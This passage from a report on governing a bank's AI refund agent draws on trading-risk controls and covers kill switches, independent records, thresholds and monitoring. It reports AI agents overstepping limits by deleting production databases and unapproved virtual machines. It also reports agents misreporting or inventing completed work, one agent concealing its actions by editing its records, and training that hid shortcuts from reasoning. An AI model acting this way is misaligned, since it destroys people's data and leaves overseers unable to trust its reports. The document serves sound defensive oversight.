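Regulators have turned much of this experience into rules. The US market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires brokers to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold for the firm or a customer, orders of an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule does not mention a kill switch, although the SEC did fault Knight for giving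 its technicians no guidance on when to disconnect. The rule already applied to Knight in August 2012, but it did not ensure that the required controls existed.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more detailed requirements, and the UK kept a version of them after leaving the EU. A firm must limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk control function must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of an event. The firm must also have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders, and must be able to tell which algorithm and trader sent each one.

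If a limit blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the EU rule allows an exception only for that specific trade. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated person must authorise it. The London trader, by contrast, had overridden hundreds of soft warnings with one click.

These controls suit the refund agent well because all its important actions have a value in pounds. They are much harder to apply to an agent that manages a company's computer systems.

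| Control on automated trading | The refund agent | An agent that manages computer systems |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value of an order | £500 per refund without approval | Deleting a spare file and deleting the customer database each count as one action |
| Limit on total exposure | £350,000 an hour | The system can count records or machines affected, but the count ignores their importance |
| Limit on messages | A maximum number of refunds a minute | A maximum number of commands a minute, which lets a single destructive command through |
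| Rejection of duplicates | No second refund of the same payment | Of little use, because ordinary work repeats commands |
| Kill switch for unexecuted orders | Cancels any refunds still on hold | Cancels only actions that the system delays |

Without a common unit, the bank has to sort actions by what they affect and whether they can be reversed, then set a separate limit for each class, such as 200 file edits an hour and no deletions of live data. The sorting depends on human judgement, and a misclassified command gets the wrong limit.

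A trading kill switch also works only because orders wait before they execute, which leaves time to cancel them. It could not cancel an agent's commands if they took effect immediately.

### Damage done in nine seconds

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was using Cursor, an AI coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. On 24 April 2026, the date given in Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that its login details did not match. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, who wrote that the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took a single command and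 nine seconds, according to Crane's account in the AI Incident Database.

Railway's version agrees on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, stored on the user's machine. The token gave access to the customer's whole Railway account. A person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same command directly to Railway's systems, the volume was deleted immediately. Railway staff knew about the difference. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, an employee had told a customer asking for help after a deletion on 13 April that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

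Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, according to a copy of his post on Readwise, but that was too late to stop the deletion. The newest backup he could recover himself was three months old. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, which keeps off-site disaster backups, later recovered the data.

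A limit on commands per minute would not have helped here, because the agent issued only one command. An alert within five seconds, as the EU requires for trading, would have left someone four seconds to read it and act. A delay would have worked, and Railway now also applies the 48-hour window to direct commands. Abdelwahab's principle is to slow down destructive actions and let recoverable ones run fast.

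### What OpenAI found in its own model

Models from other developers also take destructive actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model, working as a coding agent inside OpenAI. The company graded any misconduct from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, although OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. OpenAI recorded no level 4 behaviour, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan.

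In one internal case, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). When the model could not find them under the names given, it picked three others without asking, shut down their running processes and deleted working files. It later acknowledged that this might have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to a habit of treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

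A separate test measured whether models could finish a coding task without overwriting a user's changes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites, against 0.88 for GPT-5.5. The tasks were deliberately awkward, so the scores do not predict how often an agent destroys data in ordinary work. After GPT-5.6 Sol was released, users reported losing data. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes an investor who had given the agent full access to his Mac and lost nearly all his files.

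In tests of whether models ask for confirmation before a financial transaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.00. Without the payment system's hold, the bank would have to rely on the refund agent to ask. If the agent skipped confirmation in 2% of the cases that needed it, about two of the bank's 115 large refunds a day would go out without approval.

OpenAI advises people to supervise the model when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. That is practical for a programmer running one agent on one project, but not for the people overseeing the refund agent.

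### What a stop leaves half done

The stop has to be a hard limit as well, so the payment system should reject the agent's login and technology staff should disable its other access. The staff member on duty needs the authority to stop the agent without first reaching the owner. Restarting it should require the owner's signature.

Stopping the agent does not reverse what it has already done. When Knight finally stopped sending orders, it still held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it had not meant to sell. It made its loss on those positions. The refund agent would leave a different mess:

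- Some customers have a message promising a refund that the agent has not yet paid.
- Some payments have gone to the card network, but no confirmation has come back. If staff send them again, those customers may receive the money twice.
- The agent has paid some refunds without writing the case note.
- Wrong refunds have already reached customers, and the bank has to decide whether to ask for the money back.

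Giving every refund a unique reference number prevents double payments, provided the payment system rejects numbers it has already used. Before restarting the agent, finance staff should compare the payment system's list of refunds with the case files and resolve every claim that appears in only one of them.

New claims keep arriving while the agent is stopped. If it normally keeps pace with them, a four-hour stop leaves 9,600 waiting. Ten trained clerks, at 90 seconds a claim, could handle 1,600 of them in that time, so the bank should decide in advance whose claims come first, perhaps those of customers in financial difficulty.

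Clearing the backlog creates a further risk. Under the £350,000 hourly cap, the agent can pay about 517 refunds of average size an hour beyond its usual 2,400, so a backlog of 9,600 claims would take nearly 19 hours to clear. Managers will want to raise the cap to speed this up, just when the bank has least reason to trust the agent. Any increase should need the risk officer's agreement and expire automatically.

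### Rehearsing the recovery

The European Commission's regulation requires trading firms to review and test their continuity arrangements every year, and to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading. A bank should rehearse stopping an agent more than once a year, because a new model or a new connection can change how a stop works. One useful rehearsal is to plant a fault in a copy of the refund system and time how long staff take to notice it, decide what to do and halt the agent. The bank should run some rehearsals at night or on a public holiday, since Citigroup's error happened while the usual monitoring team was away.

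Staff should practise stopping the agent before they look for the cause of a fault. Knight's technicians looked for the cause first, and their repair spread the fault to seven more servers. Staff should also practise restoring the case files from a backup that the agent's login cannot reach. At PocketOS, the command that deleted the database also deleted the backups.

An exercise can cause losses if it isn't ended carefully. In October 2011, less than a year before its trading collapse, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test. One of its desks kept using the test data when trading opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

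The time measured in the rehearsal goes back into the formula. If staff take 25 minutes to stop an agent that is paying normal sums to the wrong people, the bank loses £120,000. The owner can then decide whether to accept that loss or to add reviewers, hold refunds for longer or slow the agent down.

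## Keeping records that do not depend on the agent's own account

Staff can stop a faulty agent only after they notice the fault, and much of their evidence comes from the agent's own case notes and daily totals. The bank therefore needs records made and kept by a system or party other than the agent that acted.

### Three kinds of misreporting

Misreporting is any false account an agent gives of its own activity. An honest error occurs when the agent has wrong information or misreads it. For example, the refund agent might mistake a time-out for a confirmation and record a payment as complete. An invented completion is a report of a step the agent never took, such as comparing a receipt with the shop's records. Concealment is leaving something out, or changing a record, so that a reviewer is less likely to find what the agent did.

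Honest errors, invented completions and concealment tend to leave different traces, so a bank can tell them apart without a theory of machine intentions. After an honest error, the system's log usually shows an attempt that failed or went wrong. After an invented completion, it shows no attempt. Concealment leaves a gap or an altered entry, provided that something outside the agent kept the original.

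*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that gave false accounts in everyday office work. The study's six agents had email accounts, file storage and a chat server, and twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail. One researcher asked an agent called Jarvis to list all the emails it had received in a 12-hour window. Jarvis listed six, then 18 when the researcher asked it to cross-check. The first answer gave no indication that two thirds of the messages were missing.

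A more serious case involved an agent called Ash. A researcher who was not its owner pressed it to delete an email containing a password. Ash had no tool for this, so with her approval it wiped its own mail setup and then reported that the secret was gone. Its owner found the message still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash's report could not show whether it had misunderstood what wiping the setup would do or had failed to check for a deletion, but the provider's copy showed that the report was wrong.

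The best-known earlier example is from July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a US software company. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to change nothing, and then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. The agent may have been guessing, but a customer who believed it might have given up on recoverable data.

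Some false reports of completed work include convincing details. Milli Chronicle (2026), a news site, reports that a chatbot misled a user for a long time by suggesting that it was forwarding the user's feedback internally. The chatbot cited internal messages and tracking identifiers that it had made up. A reference number in the refund agent's case note is equally weak evidence until someone finds the same number in the payment system.

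The clearest case of concealment occurred in the July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described earlier. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to get an unsafe change into a public software project and used false identities to persuade its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Nobody had instructed it to deceive. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI discovered the activity because its security team noticed unusual network traffic, which the agent did not report and could not hide. AISI cannot yet say how far the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise. By contrast, Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents it disclosed.

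None of this gives a bank a rate of misreporting that it can apply to its own agent, so it will have to measure that rate itself. Shapira and colleagues wanted to establish that such failures occur and did not estimate how often. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5. But it had switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it counted all unauthorised actions, whether or not they involved deception. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol grades misconduct by severity, so the low rates it reports do not show how often the model described its work falsely. Google has published a closer measure of concealment, the share of shortcuts a model left out of its written reasoning, but it comes from a small training run and not from a released product.

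### Société Générale's fictitious trades

Banks have had all of these problems before with human employees. Jérôme Kerviel, the Société Générale trader whose untruthful answers nobody questioned hard enough, cost his bank €4.9 billion. *Mission Green* (2008), the final report of the bank's internal inspectors, explains how he hid his positions. He bet on the direction of share prices and indices, which his job did not allow, and entered false trades in the opposite direction so that his overall risk looked small. The inspectors counted 947 false trades of this type. His real position reached €49 billion in January 2008.

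Asking the other party to confirm a false trade exposes it, so Kerviel chose trades that would be confirmed late or not at all. Some had a start date far in the future, and parties customarily confirm such trades only a few days before that date. Others were with a subsidiary, and the bank did not require confirmation of trades within the group. For others, he left the other party's name as "pending". He cancelled each trade before the check was due and entered a new one.

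The inspectors found that the controls had raised 39 alerts directly linked to the fraud, and concluded that staff had nearly always followed their procedures. But those procedures required staff to clear up discrepancies and did not explicitly require them to verify the trader's explanation. When Kerviel cancelled or corrected an entry, the discrepancy disappeared and staff considered the matter closed.

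Kerviel used forged emails on seven occasions, and most of them appeared to come from outside firms confirming a trade. Staff relied on the copies he forwarded. Inspectors later searched the bank's email archive and found no such messages from the supposed senders on those dates. In July 2007, staff asked a trading assistant, who worked for a separate division, about an accounting discrepancy. The assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged, so staff received Kerviel's own account from what looked like a second source.

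Kerviel was exposed when someone checked a trade with the bank he had named as the other party. On 8 January 2008 a risk team asked him about eight very large trades. The employee who received his answer later admitted that they had not understood it. Kerviel cancelled the trades the next day, and the team recorded the problem as solved. A week later the accountants found the same trades while calculating how much capital the bank had to hold. They asked for an explanation and then for documents, and received a forgery. On Saturday 19 January someone contacted the bank Kerviel had named and learned that the trade did not exist. The risk team could have called the party named on 8 January, while he was still building the position. Other fictitious trades had triggered a similar alert in July 2007.

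The bank could also have caught Kerviel without waiting for an alert. Unlike invented futures positions, real ones require a deposit with the broker that clears them. From April 2007, his trading accounted for an average of about a quarter of the net deposits his division owed to the broker's Frankfurt office, and for up to 60% in early November. The broker was a Société Générale subsidiary, but Kerviel did not write its records. It sent a daily statement broken down by account, and one account held only his centre's trades. The team that received the statements had no duty to analyse them by account and did not know that this account was his.

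Outside records can be wrong too. In November 2007 the Eurex derivatives exchange asked Société Générale about Jérôme Kerviel's trading. The bank's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) records that compliance staff and his manager accepted his unverified explanations, although these contradicted Eurex on whether he had been buying or selling. According to the final report, Eurex had the direction wrong. The staff were still wrong to leave the contradiction unresolved, because a proper check of his trades would have revealed far more than the direction of one of them.

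Both reports are a bank's account of itself, and a bank has an interest in finding that its staff followed the rules. An accounting firm reviewed the inspectors' work, but the criminal investigation prevented the inspectors from interviewing some of the people involved. Even if more staff broke the rules than the inspectors found, the procedures still did not require anyone to check what the trader told them.

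The bank can write that step into its procedures for the refund agent. Nobody may close an alert just because the agent has explained it or because the entry that caused it has gone. Whoever closes the alert must cite a record that the agent could not write. Société Générale also had no control that checked cancelled or amended trades, so the bank should list every refund, note or request that the agent cancels or replaces, and have someone review the list.

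### Written reasoning as evidence

Many AI models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This seems to show a reviewer what the agent was thinking, which Société Générale's staff could not see in the person they were questioning. If the refund agent writes that a receipt looks altered but that approving it will close the case, the reviewer learns something that would probably not be in the case note.

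But the agent writes its reasoning as well, and the text can leave out what actually determined the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) tested this with pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. They seem to have leaned towards one answer before producing the argument for it. The rate was as high as 13% for one commercial model, and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning switched on. Those models are now old, and the better ones rarely contradicted themselves. Still, the test catches only answers that conflict, and a refund decision usually has no second question to compare it with.

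Training can also make the reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts, or earning the reward without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

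Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

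If the 26% rise is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Those mentioned in the model's reasoning fell from about 89 to 80, while those left out rose from about 11 to 46. A reviewer who judged the model by its reasoning would therefore have reported a modest improvement, even though the model was taking more shortcuts.

This was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and Google cites it to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A bank could create the same pressure without training anything. If staff keep adjusting the agent's instructions until its reasoning stops mentioning shortcuts, they may end up with the version that mentions them least. Staff should judge each version by the payments it makes, and ask the supplier whether it trains on the reasoning. The bank should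 save the reasoning and investigate any admission in it, but should not treat clean reasoning as proof that the agent did nothing wrong.

### Training a model to admit faults

OpenAI has tried to get more reliable admissions by asking for them separately. After finishing a task, the model writes a "confession" that reports what it was supposed to do, whether it did it, and where it was unsure. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* describes how OpenAI added this step to a quarter of the training tasks for a version of GPT-5, its main model in 2025. OpenAI scores the confession only for honesty. The model keeps any reward it earned on the task, so admitting that it cheated does not reduce that reward.

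Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is the easiest way to earn the second reward. A model may fool the tests on a hard programming task, but it is simple for the model to show how it did so and for others to check that account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* adds that the training works even when nobody knows whether the model broke a rule. This matters because a developer that already knew could penalise the violation directly.

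In one experiment, the model had to write sentences of set lengths for an automated judge that counted badly. It learned to fool the judge by writing the required number after each sentence, whatever the real length. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the accuracy of the confessions, which it also scored, rose to nearly 100%.

For the refund agent, the limits of confessions matter more than that result. Barak and colleagues found that models are more likely to miss a fault when they were confused than when they knowingly broke a rule. An agent deceived by a forged receipt would not know it had made a mistake to confess. Confessions also cover the questions that someone thought to ask, so they may not reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. In many of OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read the confession did worse than one that read the chain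 of thought, though those tests mostly measured what had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had misbehaved.

False confessions would also be a problem. Suppose 60 of the day's 57,600 reports are false, and the agent admits 90% of those but also wrongly admits a fault in 1% of the rest. Staff would receive 54 correct confessions and about 575 mistaken ones, and the agent would still not admit the other six false reports. Confessions could help staff decide which cases to read first, but staff would need an independent record to tell which confessions were correct.

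### Comparing three records

Each refund should leave three records with different authors.

| Record | Who writes it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Case note | The refund agent | What the agent reported doing, and the reason it gave |
| Payment ledger | The payment system | Whether money left the bank, how much, when and to which card |
| Complaint | The customer | Whether anyone asked for the refund, and on what grounds |

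The third record is independent only if the bank saves the customer's own words and documents before the agent opens the case. If the agent takes complaints by chat and files a summary, the bank has two versions of events, both from the agent. The bank can check its ledger entry for the payment against an outside record, the card network's daily settlement file. It should fetch that file directly from the network. Kerviel's forgeries worked because he supplied the outside party's confirmation himself.

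The bank also has to keep the logs where the agent cannot write. Shapira and colleagues studied agents whose daily logs were designed only for adding new entries, but the agents could modify any file in their workspace, including those logs and their own instructions. For the refund agent, the payment system should send each log entry directly to separate storage that accepts new entries but refuses edits and deletions. Neither the agent's login nor the people who run the agent should have access to that storage. Entries need consecutive numbers so that a missing one leaves a visible gap, and the log should include failed and cancelled requests as well as completed payments. The person who tests the agent's permissions before launch can also try to change an old entry.

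The daily comparison then runs as follows:

1. Software outside the agent's control matches the three records by the unique reference number that every refund already carries.
2. It repeats the match a few hours later for any cases still open, because some records arrive late.
3. For each remaining mismatch, a member of the finance staff reads the system's log to see what the agent attempted.
4. If the log cannot explain the mismatch, they contact the customer or the card network.
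5. The agent's explanation may go in the file, but it cannot close the case.

Matching by reference number matters because totals can agree by accident. If the agent reports 100 refunds it never paid and leaves out 100 others it did pay, the daily totals are identical.

### One day of refunds

On one day the agent reports 57,600 refunds. The payment ledger shows 57,540, each with a matching case note. The bank has no complaint on file for 30 of those 57,540.

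| Case note | Payment | Complaint | Refunds | Value at £120 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 57,510 | £6,901,200 |
| Yes | No | Not yet checked | 60 | £7,200 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 30 | £3,600 |

The 60 missing payments may be harmless. At 40 refunds a minute, a 90-second delay between note and payment at midnight could account for all of them. Some may be refunds above £500 that are still waiting for approval. The second match removes those that have since gone through and leaves, say, 12. If the log shows that the payment system rejected nine requests that the agent recorded as paid, those nine are probably honest errors. If it shows no request for the other three, the agent made up those payments. If an earlier version of a case note differs from the current one, someone has bypassed the rule against changing old notes, and the owner should stop the agent while staff find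 out how.

The 30 payments without a complaint involve half as much money but deserve more attention, because a customer who receives £120 unexpectedly has little reason to contact the bank, while one who was promised £120 and did not get it eventually will. Comparing the agent's report with the ledger would also miss these payments, because the two match. At the same daily rate, they would cost the bank about £1.3 million a year. Some will turn out to have complaints that a branch took by phone and filed late. For the rest, staff can ask the customers whether they requested a refund, the equivalent of the call that exposed Kerviel.

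Checking the 90 mismatches at ten minutes each takes 15 hours, or about a working day for two people. The results also give the bank its own rate of misreporting, which is about one in 19,000 reports if the three invented completions are typical. The owner can see whether that rate changes when the supplier replaces the model. She should count each kind of mismatch separately, because a rise in late payments could otherwise hide a rise in invented completions.

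### What matching records cannot catch

A refund can match in all three records and still be wrong, for instance if the agent accepted a forged receipt. If one refund in a hundred were wrong, nearly all of the day's 576 bad refunds would be among the 57,510 that matched, and they would outnumber the mismatches by more than six to one. Only someone who reads the customer's evidence can find them, so the bank still needs its daily review of a random 1% of refunds, separate from the sample its auditors will draw.

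Wrongly refused claims are also hard to detect. The customer complained, the agent reported a refusal and the ledger shows no payment, so the records agree. The sample should therefore include refusals, because a comparison based on payments will always miss them.

Some actions leave no record outside the organisation. If the refund agent reads the files of customers who have no open claim, no money moves, and the only independent evidence is the access log of the bank system that holds the files. The same applies to an agent that manages computer systems, but there staff can make up for the missing outside record by checking the result themselves, as Lemkin did when he tried the rollback.

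## Giving the risk function the means to challenge an agent

Independent records show the bank what its agent did. The second line, which sits outside the refunds team, then has to judge whether that was acceptable and get something changed if it wasn't. Its staff test the agent before use, set thresholds that trigger a review, watch its live behaviour and suspend it if they have to. A bank can measure risk closely and still lose a great deal of money if its risk staff don't force a halt, as happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012.

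### JPMorgan's 330 breaches

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's excess deposits, about $350 billion. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. In the first quarter of 2012 they tripled the portfolio's net size to $157 billion, and the press began to speculate about the "London Whale" behind the trades. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, reconstructs events from nearly 90,000 documents and from recorded calls and messages, although four of the main London staff declined interviews.

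The office used five measures of risk, each with a limit or a warning level, and the portfolio exceeded all five in the first three months of 2012. Between January and April there were more than 330 breaches, or nearly three a day. The portfolio exceeded one limit, on its sensitivity to worsening credit markets, by 100% in January, 270% in early February and more than 1,000% in mid-April. In February, a separate measure put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion. Staff in the office dismissed this as "garbage", but it was close to the final loss.

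Reports of the breaches went routinely to the bank's managers, risk staff and traders, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, received one in January. But no one had to investigate a breach or reduce the position. Staff mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

The office ended one breach by changing how it measured risk. In January the portfolio exceeded both the office's and the whole bank's limits on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but its worst days. While still over the limits, the office hurriedly adopted a new model that halved the portfolio's measured risk. The traders didn't have to sell anything, and they gained room to take more risk. The bank later found that the new model relied on manual data entry and contained calculation errors, and it went back to the old model in May.

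In January 2013, a JPMorgan management task force published a review that blamed operational errors in the new model for masking the losses, according to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*. Those errors explain only part of what happened, because the old model had already registered a breach and the portfolio also exceeded the levels set for the other four measures. The risk function could have demanded a halt on any of these grounds, but some of the office's risk staff joined the traders in disputing the measures.

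The order to stop came from the business on 23 March, when Ina Drew, who ran the office, told the traders to "put phones down". By then they had built most of the position, which the bank still had to exit. Reported losses were about $719 million at the end of March, so most of the $6.2 billion came later. A halt at the first breach in January would have left the bank with a much smaller position.

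Even the loss figures were unreliable, because the traders had begun valuing their holdings at favourable prices instead of the midpoint of the market range. By 16 March they had reported losses of $161 million for the year, while a spreadsheet kept by one of them showed $593 million at midpoint prices. A threshold based on reported losses would therefore have triggered late.

### Deciding in advance what a breach triggers

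For the refund agent, the risk officer should attach an action and a deadline to every threshold, and calculate the figures from records the agent cannot write to. The most useful figure is the number of bad refunds in the daily random sample of 576. Suppose tests before launch put the agent's normal rate at one bad refund in 1,000, lower than in the earlier examples. The sample would then contain a bad refund roughly every other day.

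Four or more bad refunds in one day's sample would occur by chance about once a year. If the rate of bad refunds rose to one in a hundred, this would happen on about five days in six. If the rate only doubled, it would happen only about once a month. The officer should therefore track the monthly total too, because over 30 days a doubled rate would produce about 35 bad refunds in the sample instead of 17.

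| What the risk officer sees | What happens | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Three bad refunds in the daily sample | The officer reads the cases and the owner explains them, citing independent records | Same day |
| Four or more in the daily sample | The payment system holds new refunds for 24 hours while staff look for a common cause | One hour |
| 28 or more in 30 days of samples | Staff rerun the saved test claims and compare the results with those from launch | Two days |
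| A refund to a card other than the original | The officer suspends the agent, because a hard limit has failed | At once |
| A model version that the owner has not accepted | The officer suspends the agent until staff have tested the new version | At once |
| No sample, record comparison or monitor results | The hourly cap falls to £100,000 until the checks resume | Two hours |

The last row guards against false reassurance, because a check that has stopped running raises no alerts.

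The bank also needs a rule that nobody may do what JPMorgan did and raise a threshold, or change how the bank measures the agent against it, while the agent is over it. If someone proposes a new monitor that raises half as many alerts, the bank should run the old and new monitors on the same refunds and have staff read the cases on which they disagree. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the agent has improved or the new monitor misses more faults. The Senate subcommittee recommended investigating both limit breaches and models that substantially lower measured risk.

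The risk officer must be able to suspend the agent without the owner's consent. Restarting it should then require both the officer's and the owner's signatures. The owner can appeal to the chief risk officer, but the agent stays off during the appeal. Because the officer can only stop or slow the agent, the owner still decides whether to approve refunds or change the agent's instructions. This weakens the objection that the power to suspend draws the second line into running the business and makes it less independent.

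The officer's reluctance to suspend the agent is a bigger practical problem. Every hour of suspension leaves 2,400 claims waiting, and colleagues will complain. If the rate of bad refunds doubled to two in 1,000, the extra loss would be about £6,900 a day, which hardly justifies suspending the agent. If it reached one in twenty, the bank would be losing about £346,000 a day. An officer who can only switch the agent off will probably wait too long to do it, so the officer also needs smaller measures, such as holding refunds, lowering the cap or returning to the previous model.

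### Why model validation fits agents badly

Before launch, the risk function has to establish what the agent normally does. Banks usually test models through validation, which US regulators described in 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7. Validators check whether a model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with real outcomes and keep monitoring it in use. If a credit model predicts that 2% of borrowers will default and 4% do, the validators know something is wrong.

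The guidance also called for "effective challenge", or critical review by people with the expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed. It led banks to spend heavily on regular validation, documentation and organisational structures, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Orrick. Such work suits a model that turns a fixed set of inputs into a number.

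A refund agent's task is open-ended, and no later event reveals its mistakes as a default reveals a bad credit score, because a customer whose forged receipt was accepted has no reason to report it. Validators therefore need test claims with known answers. To be 95% confident that the agent makes fewer than one error in 1,000 claims, they need it to process about 3,000 without an error. The agent can do this in 75 minutes, but a person who spends 90 seconds on each claim needs 75 hours to establish the right answers. The result also applies only to claims like those in the test, and next month's forgeries may be different.

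The agent's behaviour also depends on its tools and what it reads. A model that handles refunds safely with read-only access may do something unexpected once it can edit customer records. Galletti (2026), in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems*, warns that an agent pursuing its assigned goal can take an unexpected action that creates vulnerabilities, and that these may be hard to spot in real time. Validators should therefore test the whole system, including the instructions, tools, permissions and data the agent will have in live use. Their test claims should include forged receipts, contradictory evidence and documents with hidden text telling the agent to approve the payment.

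Validation results go out of date when a supplier updates its model. If the supplier replaces the model every three months, a yearly validation describes a version that the bank used for only a quarter of the year. Banks also know less about a supplier's model than about one they built. According to MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026), the FCA spoke to around 140 firms during 2025 and reported that they found it challenging to assess whether suppliers' use of AI fitted their own risk frameworks.

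### What regulators have put in place of the old guidance

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. A footnote describes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" and excludes both from the guidance. Banks must use their general risk management practices to decide what controls such systems need. An article in American Banker criticises this for leaving bankers to sort out many of the problems themselves. The agencies plan to ask for information on generative and agentic AI, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

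Because of this exclusion, the agent would not count as a model under the guidance, but a simple statistical monitor that scores each of its refunds for risk probably would. If the bank replaced that monitor with a generative AI model, the new monitor would fall outside the guidance too.

The revision is also looser than its predecessor in other ways. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. According to a summary on daily.dev, a site for software developers, the revision replaces yearly revalidation with a schedule based on each model's importance. That could help with agents, since a bank could validate them after every change instead of waiting for a yearly review.

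A bank can still borrow from the text. The agencies kept the principle of effective challenge and wrote that challengers need "organizational standing and influence" to bring about change. JPMorgan's risk staff either lacked that standing and influence or did not use them. The agencies also accept that a bank may sometimes have to use a model before validation is complete, and suggest limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until then. The refund agent could start this way, with a cap of £20,000 an hour and staff checking a much larger share of its decisions.

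The UK's FCA has said it will not write AI-specific rules. Instead, on 19 October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws these examples from supervision, contact with industry and schemes in which firms test AI systems. They cover the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026).

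*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the regulator found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring in firms' use of AI, and that governance was lagging behind deployment. The regulator also warned of "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*). The risk officer should therefore not accept the supplier's test results for the refund agent in place of the bank's own.

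Lawyers disagree more about how useful the regulator's examples are than about its attitude to enforcement. Some expect a crackdown on failings the FCA found at more than 200 firms, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*. But Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. LawFuel's article advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and have evidence ready. A risk officer can prepare by keeping a dated log of every threshold, breach and resulting action.

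### What live monitors can see

A daily sample reveals a fault hours after it begins. A bank can find faults sooner with a monitor, which is software that reads an agent's actions or reasoning and flags suspect cases. The simplest monitors apply fixed rules, such as flagging any customer's third refund in a month. Monitors are often AI models themselves, which can compare a refund claim with the receipt and detect problems nobody wrote a rule for. But an AI monitor that relies on the agent's written reasoning can miss whatever the reasoning leaves out.

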